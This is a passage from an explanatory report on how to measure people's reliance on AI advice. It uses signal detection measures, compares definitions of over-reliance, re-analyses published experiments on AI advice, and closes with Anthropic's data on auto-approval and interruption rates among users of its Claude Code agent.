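| 2 | 12 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 88% |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

If we plot *H* against *F* for each cut-off and join the points, the area under the curve measures discrimination across all the cut-offs. The area is 0.5 for someone who can't tell good output from bad and 1 for someone who always can. Here it is 0.81, so a randomly chosen good draft would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one 81 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

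Calculating the area doesn't require assuming bell curves. One can also use the ratings to check the assumption behind d-prime that the two curves are equally wide. If d-prime changed a lot from one cut-off to the next, that would be a warning that they aren't. In this example it is 1.28, 1.37 and 1.39 at the three cut-offs, so the assumption does little harm.

### Two meanings of over-reliance

Many experiments report an over-reliance rate, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, and an under-reliance rate, the share of its right answers that they reject. Researchers define "accept" in two ways, which can give very different rates, so the reported rates may not equal *F* and 1 − *H*.

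The older definition is based only on the person's final answer. If the AI is wrong and the person's final answer is the same wrong answer, that counts as over-reliance, even if the person had given that answer before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments in their review used this definition.

Suppose an AI gets 100 two-option questions wrong, and a person working alone would get 75 of them right. The person makes 25 mistakes before seeing any advice, then switches 15 of the 75 right answers to wrong ones because the AI disagrees. Under the older definition, the over-reliance rate is 40 percent, although the AI caused only 15 of the 40 mistakes. Among the 75 questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed, the rate is 20 percent.

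Let *p* be the person's unaided accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong, and *F* the rate at which they give up right answers for wrong advice. If they never abandon an answer that the AI shares, then with two options

older over-reliance rate = (1 − *p*) + *pF*.

Someone who never sees the advice therefore has an over-reliance rate of 1 − *p*. The rate is higher still when the same items are hard for both the person and the AI. In the earlier example with half easy and half hard items, the person is right on 75 percent of all items but on only 59 percent of those the AI gets wrong, so their measured over-reliance would be 41 percent even if they had never seen the AI's answers.

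Schemmer and colleagues avoid the problem with two measures that use only items on which the first answer and the advice conflict and one of them is right:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of items on which the person switches to the AI's answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of items on which the person keeps their answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

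These are *H* and 1 − *F* for cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. Ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use at least one of these measures. Someone who ignores the AI completely scores 100 percent on relative self-reliance, so researchers have to interpret the two together.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced the measures in an experiment where about 200 people judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was normally 86 percent accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half its answers were wrong. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

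| Group | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | *H* − *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 1.5 points | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 8.3 points | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The last three columns are calculated from the published rates. The participants who rejected 71.9 percent of the wrong advice also rejected 70.4 percent of the right advice, so they barely distinguished between the two. They mostly kept their own answers whether the AI was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues, however, interpret the 71.9 percent as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

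Schemmer and colleagues also argue that the highlighted words did more than make people accept more advice, because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. Each rate has a standard error of about 3 points. If the four errors are independent, the 6.9-point gain in *H* − *F* has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

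### Does trust change discrimination or the criterion?

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured trust and reliance in the same sessions. Laypeople each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms. On every problem, participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

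When the AI contradicted their first diagnosis, doctors accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8 percent if it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise. The first comparison alone would suggest that trust makes doctors worse at judging advice, because it leaves out the correct diagnoses they rejected.

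Combining these figures gives a rough *H* of 0.32 and *F* of 0.08 at low trust, and 0.60 and 0.26 at high trust. D-prime is then about 0.9 in both cases, while the criterion falls from about 0.9 to 0.2. If that is right, more trusting doctors accepted more of both the good and the bad advice, but were about as good at telling them apart as less trusting doctors. The figures are approximate because medium trust is included in both published comparison groups, "lower" trust and "otherwise". There were also only 20 doctors.

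Srinivasan and Thomason then tested whether the AI could reduce these errors by responding to trust. When a participant's trust was high, for example, the AI gave reasons why its own answer might be wrong. One of their measures was the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, which equals 1 − (*H* − *F*). This is a better test than over-reliance alone, which any warning can reduce by making people reject more answers, both right and wrong. At high trust, the sum fell by 19 to 36 percent across the three set-ups.

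A fall in the sum doesn't always mean better discrimination, because a very lenient person can lower it by becoming stricter. That explanation seems unlikely for the doctors because, on the rough figures above, they leaned slightly towards rejection even at high trust, so becoming stricter would have raised the sum.

### Berger and colleagues' ten datasets

The broadest evidence on discrimination comes from the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, which contain 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. People adopted 34 percent of the right advice that contradicted their first answers and 20 percent of the wrong advice, so *H* is 0.34 and *F* is 0.20.

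The following is arithmetic from those averages and not a result that Berger and colleagues report:

- *d′* = *z*(0.34) − *z*(0.20) = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43
- *c* = −(−0.41 − 0.84) / 2 = 0.63

People were only slightly able to tell right advice from wrong, and they were reluctant to change their minds. With a d-prime of 0.43, someone comparing one right and one wrong piece of advice would prefer the right one only about 62 percent of the time.

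This reluctance to accept the advice lowered people's accuracy. They ended up right in only 52 percent of the disagreements, whereas accepting all the advice would have made them right in about 62 percent, the AI's own accuracy in those cases. At their level of discrimination, a d-prime of 0.43, the best possible criterion would have brought them to 63 percent, about one percentage point better than accepting everything.

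The two definitions of over-reliance give opposite impressions of the same data. Berger and colleagues report that the AI was right in 77 percent of cases overall. In every 100 cases, then, it was wrong in 23, and people had first been right in about 13 of those and wrong in the other 10. After seeing the advice, they were wrong in 12.6 of the 23. Doing the same for the AI's right answers gives this table, which is again arithmetic from rounded averages:

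| Definition | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Older definition, all cases | 55% | 18% |
| Initial disagreements only | 20% | 66% |

A researcher using the first row would worry that people accept too much from the AI, while one using the second would worry that they resist it.

Berger and colleagues compared advice with the tie-breaking procedure described earlier, in which a second person settles disagreements without seeing the AI's answer. The procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. They attribute the advantage to people being poor at telling right advice from wrong and also relying on advice too little.

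Judging from the averages, the second reason seems to matter more. The second person sided with the AI in 71 percent of disagreements where it was right and in 53 percent where it was wrong. This gives a d-prime of 0.48, compared with 0.43 for people who received advice, so the second person was barely better at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. But the second person's criterion was −0.31 instead of 0.63, which means siding with the AI far more often. This raised accuracy because the AI was right in most disagreements.

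But pooled figures can hide how much datasets differ. Berger and colleagues estimate d-prime and the criterion separately for each dataset and report stark differences. With the hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than the participants, participants were both poor at telling good advice from bad and too reluctant to accept it. Accepting more would have been enough to make advice at least as good as the tie-breaking procedure. With the book reviews, where both the AI and the participants were highly accurate, the criterion was already close to neutral, and only a large improvement in discrimination would have done the same. The pooled criterion of 0.63 describes the hotel reviews better than the book reviews.

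Pooling also tends to lower d-prime. The lenient and strict reviewers each have a d-prime of 1.03, but averaging their rates gives an *H* of 0.65 and an *F* of 0.35, for a d-prime of 0.77. The figure of 0.43 may therefore understate how well a typical person in these datasets told good output from bad.

Berger and colleagues also looked for groups that used advice better. Neither explanations nor people's own skill at the task had a consistent effect on d-prime or the criterion. The least accurate people didn't systematically accept more advice, even though they had the most to gain from it.

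Their estimates come from two kinds of study. In six datasets, including the two on colonoscopy, the same people judged the same cases with and without advice. The colonoscopy sessions were at least two weeks apart, so some changes of diagnosis may be ordinary inconsistency and not a response to the AI. The other four datasets compared separate groups, so Berger and colleagues inferred adoption from the no-advice control groups mentioned earlier. They set adoption to zero when the group with advice seemed to move away from the AI's answer, which probably overstates adoption somewhat in cases where few people changed their minds.

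### The quiz teams

Gor and colleagues studied experienced trivia players, who seem to have used advice much better. In one part of each game, a team agreed on a first answer, saw two AI teammates' suggestions with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave its final answer. Gor and colleagues report under-reliance of 3.9 percent and over-reliance of 1.7 percent, but these averages combine very different situations.

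| Situation | Responses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance, overall | 998 | 3.9% |
| One AI shared the team's wrong answer | 31 | 64.5% |
| No AI shared it | 967 | 2.0% |
| Over-reliance, overall | 666 | 1.7% |
| At least one AI shared the team's right answer | 604 | 0.5% |
| No AI shared it | 62 | 12.9% |

About 20 of the 39 missed chances to adopt a right answer came from just 31 responses, in which one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. Over-reliance was low largely because teams that were right nearly always had at least one AI that agreed with them. When neither AI agreed, they gave up the right answer in 8 of 62 cases (12.9 percent), which is the better figure to compare with the 20 percent in Berger and colleagues' data.

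The under-reliance rate also varied with how confident teams were in their first answers. Teams were unsure in 820 of the 998 responses behind the rate, and in those they missed a correct suggestion only 1.1 percent of the time. In the 178 responses where they were confident, they missed it 16.9 percent of the time. A tournament with easier questions, and so more confident teams, could have produced a much higher under-reliance rate from the same players.

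The denominators in Gor and colleagues' study don't seem to fit its definitions. Under-reliance is possible only when a team's first answer is wrong, and over-reliance only when it is right, so the two groups can't overlap. Yet together they contain 1,664 responses, and the study collected only 1,440. The rates may still be roughly right, but it would be unwise to calculate a d-prime from them.

When the two AIs disagreed, teams also had to choose between them. A general willingness to accept AI answers doesn't help with this choice, which resembles the comparison of one good and one bad output that the area under the curve describes. The share of such cases in which teams picked the right AI rose from 27.1 to 75.0 percent over the tournament. The first figure is below the 50 percent expected from a coin toss, perhaps because teams could also reject both suggestions.

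Gor and colleagues also offer a possible reason why it is hard to tell right AI answers from wrong ones. They measured 57 features of the AIs' explanations and tested how well each one predicted whether the AI was right and whether teams chose its answer. Signs that the AI had understood the question predicted correctness with 76 percent accuracy but were poor predictors of which answer teams chose. Quotation marks predicted the teams' choice with 70 percent accuracy but only weakly predicted correctness. Whether an explanation cited specific clues from the question was among the best predictors of both.

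### What can distort these measures

All these measures require correct answers, and a few grading mistakes can do a lot of damage. Suppose someone grades the careful reviewer's 100 drafts and mislabels one in ten of each kind. The group labelled faulty then contains 18 faulty drafts and 8 good ones, and the reviewer approved most of those 8. The reviewer's *F* appears to be 0.33 instead of 0.10, and d-prime falls from 2.32 to 1.39. Because good drafts are so much more common than faulty ones, a small share of mislabelled good drafts makes up a large part of the faulty group. (When errors are rare, *F* also rests on few cases and is imprecise even with perfect grading.)

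*F* also depends on how easy the AI's errors are to spot. Consider someone who accepts 80 percent of an AI's right answers, 10 percent of its glaring errors and 60 percent of its subtle ones. An upgrade removes most of the glaring errors:

| | Glaring errors per 100 answers | Subtle errors per 100 answers | Errors accepted | *F* | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.23 | 1.60 |
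| After | 3 | 5 | 3.3 | 0.41 | 1.06 |

The person responds to each kind of answer as before and accepts fewer errors in total, but their measured discrimination drops by a third. D-prime and *H* − *F* are therefore better for comparing people who judge the same outputs than for comparing different versions of an AI.

The same problem affects comparisons between people when researchers use only the items on which a person initially disagreed with the AI, because those items differ from person to person. When an expert is wrong and the AI is right, the item is probably harder than most of those a novice gets wrong. An expert who rejects the AI's answer on such an item may face a harder decision than the novice does.

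Stating a first answer may also anchor people to it, which would raise the criterion. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used this design at least once, so the design may cause some of the reluctance that researchers find. Researchers can avoid this anchoring by comparing people who get advice with a separate group who don't.

D-prime can also mislead when the two bell curves differ in width. Suppose that impressions of right answers vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of wrong ones, and that the curves' centres are separated by one standard deviation of the narrower curve. A person who accepts half of the wrong answers then has a d-prime of 0.67. If they become stricter and accept only 2 percent, their d-prime doubles to 1.33, although their ability to judge the answers hasn't changed. Graded ratings would reveal the difference in width, but a record of accepted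 and rejected answers would not.

Delegation is even harder to assess, because researchers need to know how both the person and the AI would have done on each item, and they often see only one result. Suppose a log shows that a person delegated 60 items, of which the AI got 48 right, and kept 40, of which the person got 34 right. The log doesn't show how many of the 60 delegated items the person would have got right alone. If they would have got 57 right, they delegated too much, but if they would have got only 30 right, delegating was a good decision.

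Gor and colleagues faced this problem in the part of the game where an unmuted AI could buzz in by itself. When the AI answered early and got the question wrong, nobody could know whether a human teammate would have got it right, so the researchers had to estimate the value of muting. By that estimate, teams gained 79 percent of the points possible with perfect foresight and made 73 percent of their muting decisions too late.

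Researchers can easily fill in half of the missing results by running the AI on the items that people kept. For the other half, they have to ask people to do a random sample of the items they delegated. Even then, many items won't show whether keeping or delegating was the more accurate choice, because the person and the AI would both be right or both be wrong.

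## Which published conclusions rested on these rates, and what do re-analyses show?

Agreement and switch rates are common in research on AI advice. Of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, eight reported an agreement rate and eight reported a switch rate. Sixteen reported final accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance and 8 under-reliance. The wider field probably relies on raw rates more than these experiments did, because the review looked for measures of appropriate reliance and left out several studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

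At least five of the 13 experiments that measured over-reliance did not measure under-reliance. Their results therefore can't show whether participants used better judgement or were just more reluctant to accept advice in general.

A paper that reports a raw rate isn't necessarily wrong, depending on what the researchers compared. Several well-known studies hold up fairly well when re-examined. They used AI systems that are now outdated, such as a 2018 classifier that simply weighed the words in a text and, in a 2023 experiment, an AI that picked one of four answers to a logic question. People may rely more or less on current assistants, but the problems with the rates come from arithmetic and apply to any AI.

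### Splitting the loss in two

The framework of Guo and colleagues offers a way to re-examine such studies. It starts from the items on which a person's own answer differs from the AI's, and treats each as a choice between the two answers. It then compares four scores:

- The best fixed choice is the score from always taking the AI's answer or always taking the person's, whichever is higher.
- The ideal score belongs to an imaginary decision-maker who sees the item and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and takes the likelier one.
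- The ideal score at the person's reliance level belongs to the same imaginary decision-maker, who must now take the AI's answer exactly as often as the real person did. This decision-maker takes it where the AI's advantage is greatest.
- The last score is the one the real person achieved.

The difference between the ideal score and the best fixed choice is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues measure two losses as shares of that gain:

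reliance loss = (ideal − ideal at the person's reliance level) / (ideal − best fixed choice)

discrimination loss = (ideal at the person's reliance level − person's score) / (ideal − best fixed choice).

Reliance loss comes from relying on the AI too much or too little, and discrimination loss from relying on it for the wrong items.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-option items. The AI is right on 80 percent of the 50 familiar items and 30 percent of the 50 unfamiliar ones. The person takes the AI's answer on 40 familiar and 30 unfamiliar items, a reliance level of 70 percent.

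| Who decides | AI's answer taken, familiar cases | AI's answer taken, unfamiliar cases | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the person | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Always the AI | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 50 | 0 | 75 |
| Ideal decision-maker at 70% reliance | 50 | 20 | 67 |
| Real person | 40 | 30 | 57 |

Deciding case by case whether to rely on the AI could produce up to 20 more right answers than the best fixed choice. The person loses 8 of those by relying on the AI too often (a reliance loss of 40 percent) and 10 by relying on it in the wrong cases (a discrimination loss of 50 percent), so they gain only 2.

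The example also illustrates Guo and colleagues' objection to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends only on whether the AI turned out to be right. The ideal decision-maker accepts 50 of the AI's answers, 10 of them wrong, and rejects 50, 15 of them right. The usual definition would count 10 instances of over-reliance and 15 of under-reliance, even though the decision-maker made the best possible choice every time given what could be known beforehand.

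The usual definition also treats all mistakes alike. Accepting a wrong answer is a small error if the AI and the person were about equally likely to be right, and a large one if the AI was clearly less likely to be right. Guo and colleagues instead measure the expected loss. If neither the AI nor the person knew anything about the task, every reliance level would give the same result, so the framework would find no reliance loss.

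The two losses describe how a person falls short of an ideal decision-maker, but not what that person should change. Someone who can't tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones does best by always taking the AI's answer, which gives 55 right answers, a reliance loss of 100 percent and no discrimination loss. If this person matched the ideal reliance level by taking the AI's answer in a random half of cases, the reliance loss would fall to zero, but only 50 answers would be right. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, steps to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

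### Following a classifier of hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that adds up weights for the words in a text, classified about 87 percent of the 320 reviews correctly. For each type of display, 80 workers judged 20 reviews apiece.

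Workers without help were right 51.1 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 61.9 percent for those who saw the classifier's verdict and to 72.5 percent for those who also saw a heatmap shading the words the classifier weighted most heavily. It was 74.6 percent for those who saw the verdict and a statement that the classifier was about 87 percent accurate, but no heatmap.

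Lai and Tan measured trust by an agreement rate, the share of reviews on which workers followed the classifier. Workers followed it on 78.7 percent of reviews with the heatmap and 73.4 percent with a heatmap that shaded words at random. Both rates were higher than when workers saw only the verdict, so they concluded that explanations increase trust and that even irrelevant details can do so.

As a comparison between displays, this is sound. The reviews and the verdicts were the same throughout, and each worker saw only one type of display. Baseline agreement was therefore about 51 percent for every group and can't explain the differences. (A real heatmap may also have helped workers judge for themselves, since it raised accuracy slightly even without the verdict.)

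The same figures are much weaker evidence of calibrated trust. When there are only two options, we can use accuracy and the agreement rate to calculate how often people followed right and wrong verdicts. With the heatmap, workers must have followed about 79 percent of the right verdicts and 74 percent of the wrong ones. If they had followed a random 78.7 percent of verdicts, they would have been right 71.2 percent of the time, barely less than the 72.5 percent they achieved. Nearly all of their gain over unaided workers came from following a good classifier more often.

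Lai and Tan themselves also compared how often workers followed right and wrong verdicts. Workers followed right verdicts more often than wrong ones with all five displays that included a verdict, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. They conclude that people can "somewhat" tell when the classifier is right, which seems about as much as the data support.

Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that always following the classifier would have beaten the workers, whichever display they saw. The ideal decision-maker did only slightly better, which is unsurprising because people who are right about half the time can correct only about half of the classifier's errors, or roughly 7 reviews in 100. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether a person and an AI together can outperform either one alone. But Lai and Tan mainly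 asked whether machine help improves people's decisions, and their finding that it does still holds.

The re-analysis found a difference between two displays that had produced similar levels of "trust". Reliance loss was about the same with the heatmap and the accuracy statement, but discrimination loss was smaller with the statement. Guo and colleagues suggest that the statement helped workers see when the classifier was more likely than they were to be right.

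The statement was the same for every review, so it is hard to see how it could have helped workers tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Accuracy differed by only 2.1 percentage points between the two displays, with a standard error of at least 1.6. However, workers who saw the statement followed right verdicts significantly more often than wrong ones, while those who saw the real heatmap did not. The difference may be real, but its cause is unclear.

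Lai and Tan's most informative use of the raw rate was to compare workers who saw the same verdicts but different claims about the classifier's accuracy. Some workers read that it was 70, 60 or 50 percent accurate. They followed it only slightly less often as the claimed accuracy fell, and those who read "50 percent" still followed it more often than workers who read no figure. The question had two options, so 50 percent accuracy was no better than chance and gave workers no reason to follow the classifier more.

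Here an agreement rate is enough to show that workers' trust was poorly calibrated to the information they had, because only the statement changed. The percentage seems to have been part of the problem, since workers followed the classifier about 10 percent less when the statement added that 50 percent meant being correct 5 out of 10 times. That was roughly as often as workers who saw no figure.

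### When over-reliance costs little

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used an AI about as accurate as the participants, which left more room for person and AI to improve on each other. In the part that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, participants answered four-option questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation. Others also saw an explanation of its most likely answer, of its two most likely answers, or of one or two depending on the question.

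Bansal and colleagues found that participants with AI advice were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not increase this advantage, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The researchers suggested that explanations failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the AI.

Bansal and colleagues separated right recommendations from wrong ones instead of relying on a raw rate alone. This showed that explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations but no better at telling which were right.

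The re-analysis supports the main results. People working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone, and explanations did not significantly reduce either reliance loss or discrimination loss. Every group relied on the AI more than the ideal level, but this over-reliance explained very little of the gap between participants and the ideal decision-maker, and discrimination loss explained far more.

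Suppose the disagreements between a person and an AI are ranked by how much more likely the AI is to be right. An ideal decision-maker accepts the AI's answers from the top of the ranking down to the point where the two are equally likely to be right. Someone who goes a little past that point loses little accuracy, because the extra questions are nearly toss-ups. Someone who accepts the right number of answers but takes many from the bottom, where the person is much more likely to be right, loses much more.

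Guo and colleagues therefore recommend designing explanations that help people recognise where the AI is likely to succeed or fail. They point out that many explanation methods describe how the AI reached its answer, which may not help with that. A general warning about the AI's accuracy might solve much of the problem if it were mainly over-reliance.

### Equal accuracy in different conditions

Guo and colleagues also re-analysed an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants read a defendant's profile, then gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. One group saw the AI's prediction from the start, while the other made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or error rates. They also found that participants'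 probabilities did not map consistently onto their yes-or-no answers.

The re-analysis also found that the two kinds of answer differ, with people doing better when they gave probabilities. However, the scoring favours that result. Guo and colleagues score each answer as 1 minus the squared error, so a yes-or-no answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Someone who knows nothing would score 0.75 by always saying "50 percent", but would average 0.5 by tossing a coin for a yes-or-no answer. Stronger evidence comes from comparing people with and without the AI on the same kind of answer, which shows that advice improved their probabilities but made little difference to their yes-or-no answers.

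Guo and colleagues disagree with the original analysis about the effect of seeing the AI's prediction first. The two groups had different best fixed choices and ideal scores, so equal accuracy did not mean that they had used the AI equally well. The group that predicted before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first may therefore help people rely on the AI at a better overall rate without helping them choose when to rely on it.

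This is the least certain of the revised interpretations. People who saw the AI's prediction from the start gave no unaided answer, so we can't tell when they would have disagreed with it. The original conclusion also rested on accuracy and error rates, so the conflict between the two interpretations isn't evidence against using a raw reliance rate.

### How reliable is the ideal decision-maker?

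All three re-analyses depend on estimating what an ideal decision-maker would have scored, and the main method tends to set that score too high. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 different texts, each is right half the time, and nothing in the texts reveals which of them is right. The ideal decision-maker can then expect 50 right answers. But if each text appears only once in the data, the method calculates the ideal score as if the decision-maker knew in advance who was right on each text, which gives a score of 100.

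A person who scored 50 would appear to have a large discrimination loss, even though nobody could have done better. Statisticians call this overfitting. In the extreme case, the ideal decision-maker accepts the AI's answer exactly when it turns out to be right. Guo and colleagues set out to replace that standard.

Guo and colleagues recognise this problem and treat the estimate as an upper bound. To get a lower bound, they group similar items and tell the ideal decision-maker only which group an item belongs to, which can only lower the ideal score. But with too many groups the calculation would overfit again, so they choose the number of groups partly by testing the estimated score on held-out data.

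They report that all their conclusions held under this check. In the LSAT experiment, reliance loss was still modest and discrimination loss was the main problem. With the hotel reviews, always following the classifier was again nearly as good as the ideal. For the re-arrest predictions, their description of the check is confusing, but it appears to mean that seeing the AI's prediction from the start reduced reliance loss, the opposite of their main result.

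Guo and colleagues also re-sample the data repeatedly to estimate how much the scores vary by chance. Re-sampling doesn't correct an estimate that is consistently too high, so the grouped analysis is the more important safeguard.

It is also unclear what the ideal decision-maker should be assumed to know. The text of an LSAT question determines its answer, so a perfect reader would always choose correctly. A large discrimination loss compared with such a reader shows that participants could in principle have chosen better, but not that any realistic display would have helped them. The comparison with grouped items is closer to what a person might learn, such as that the AI does badly on a certain kind of question.

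### Experiments that varied accuracy or showed confidence

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that laypeople's trust in a model depended on both the accuracy researchers stated and the accuracy people observed in practice, and that the effect of stated accuracy could change with observed accuracy. The researchers measured trust by asking people how much they trusted the model and by how often people revised their predictions to match the model's, which is closely related to a switch rate.

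Switch rates are good evidence for the effect of stated accuracy if every group sees the same items and predictions. The effect of observed accuracy is harder to isolate, because a more accurate model also changes which disagreements people face. Yin and colleagues also asked participants about their trust, and these answers are useful additional evidence because a change in the mix of disagreements doesn't automatically change them.

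Zhang and colleagues used both agreement and switch rates in their income-prediction experiments. Their main conclusion, that showing the AI's confidence in each prediction helps people decide when to follow it, still stands. People who can recognise some good advice on their own might switch more often when the AI is confident, even without seeing its confidence score. But participants who weren't shown scores did not, so the scores probably caused the effect.

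The conclusions about explanations are less secure because they come from the small second experiment, where switch rates differed between the displays but agreement rates did not measurably differ.

### Flat rates and falling accuracy

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reported raw rates alongside relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, so readers can see what the raw rates alone would have missed. In the experiment, 249 online workers answered four-option logic questions, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answers. The researchers set the AI to be right on four of the six questions in each of two batches.

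After each batch, workers estimated how many questions they had answered correctly. He and colleagues sorted them by how their first estimate compared with their actual score. These are the averages for the first batch:

| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Switch rate | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Relative AI reliance | 65% | 58% | 27% |
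| Relative self-reliance | 67% | 41% | 27% |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |

The first two groups had nearly the same agreement and switch rates, but their accuracy differed by 11 percentage points. He and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to workers in the first group being better at keeping their own correct answers when the AI's advice was wrong.

He et al. also concluded that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. The association is clear, but the way they grouped workers could have produced part of it. The AI was right on four of the six questions, so workers who rejected its advice tended to score lower, and a lower score makes an overestimate more likely. Overconfidence may have made people reject advice, but rejecting good advice could also have put them in the overestimating group.

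Between the two batches, some workers received a tutorial in which they answered four more questions, saw the correct answers and read explanations of their mistakes. Among those who had underestimated their first score, agreement then rose only from 68 to 70 percent and switching from 47 to 48 percent. A researcher who tracked only those two rates would have missed that accuracy fell from 73 to 55 percent, relative AI reliance from 68 to 45 percent and relative self-reliance from 72 to 30 percent.

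He and colleagues interpret the fall as harm from the tutorial, perhaps because it made these workers overconfident or because they had seen the AI make mistakes. But much of the fall could be regression to the mean, the tendency of people with unusually high or low scores to score closer to the average next time. If someone has a 57 percent chance of getting each question right, about the average accuracy in this study, their score on a batch of six questions will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

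Workers who happened to do well in the first batch were more likely to have underestimated their score, and would probably have done worse in the second batch even without a tutorial. Those who had overestimated their score improved from 46 to 51 percent accuracy, as regression to the mean would also predict. Luck affects the relative reliance measures even more. The AI was wrong on only two questions per batch, so each worker's relative self-reliance depended on at most two decisions.

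The randomised comparison avoids this problem because chance, not earlier scores, determined who received the tutorial. He and colleagues compared all the workers' results on the second batch by whether they had received the tutorial and whether they had seen explanations of the AI's advice. Neither the tutorial nor the explanations had a significant effect on any of the six measures of accuracy and reliance at the study's threshold of 0.0125. The closest result was the tutorial's effect on relative AI reliance (p = 0.031).

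## What do approval and auto-approve rates say about trust in deployed AI agents?

Companies that sell AI agents have records of far more approvals than any laboratory could collect. The best-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission by default before doing either. Users could answer each request or turn on full auto-approval, which let the agent act without asking.

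### Auto-approval rises with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Anthropic writes that the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". Digital Watch's news summary omits that hedge from its title, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

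Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, since a user who has turned off the prompts can stop a bad action only by interrupting, but something else probably contributed to the rise. If auto-approval went from 20 to 40 percent of turns and nothing else changed, the change of method would explain the whole rise only if users interrupted about 1 percent of turns with prompts and 21 percent of turns without them. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

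Interrupting isn't always a sign of monitoring, either. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons users interrupted, 32 percent of interruptions were to provide missing technical context or corrections, 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent were because users had enough help to continue alone.

### Other reasons for the rise

Anthropic doesn't discuss the possibility that dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 100 people start using the agent, 20 who always auto-approve and 80 who never do. If all 20 auto-approvers but only 30 of the others reach 750 sessions, the auto-approval rate doubles to 40 percent without anyone changing their habits.

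People with 750 sessions were unusual. The data cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study 152 days later, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. Many of them may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Comparing their first 50 sessions with their later ones would show how much their behaviour changed.

Better models may also explain why people auto-approve more over time, because their later sessions are more likely to use a newer model. If so, their trust may really have risen, but the agent has improved too.

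Anthropic considers the effect of model releases only on a different measure, the length of the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause. But if people revise their beliefs as slowly as participants did in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a sudden improvement could also produce a smooth rise.

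*AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, a company that analyses software teams' work, did find that the longest agent turns temporarily got longer after a model release. They held steady at 70 to 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6, spiked above 150 minutes when people began using Opus 4.7, and then settled near 90. But long turns don't necessarily reflect trust. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish.

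Anthropic notes that, because manual approval was the default, some of the rise in auto-approval may come from users adjusting the product to preferences they already had. It also notes that, in other software built on its models, approving every step becomes less practical as tasks get longer. Humans were involved in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks there and 67 percent on complex ones. The same could be true of Claude Code users whose projects grow.

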